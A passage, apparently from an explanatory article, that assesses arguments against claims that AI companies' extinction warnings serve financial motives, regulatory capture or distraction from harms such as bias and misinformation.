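Coxon's own case also fits poorly with a financial motive, because he reportedly left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested.

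Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The employees' letter of July 2026 gives this some support, since a company interested only in sales would have little reason to want to develop its products more slowly. The letter is weaker evidence against the theory of regulatory capture, because a slower pace under government supervision might suit the companies already in the lead.

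Alexander's first two arguments are about motives, so they count more against Seymour than against Serazio. They also weaken Bender's 2023 accusation that the warnings were a deliberate distraction. They do not rule out the milder possibility that honest warnings about extinction leave less public attention for bias, data theft and misinformation. Settling that would require measuring whether coverage and regulation of those harms decline when extinction is in the news.
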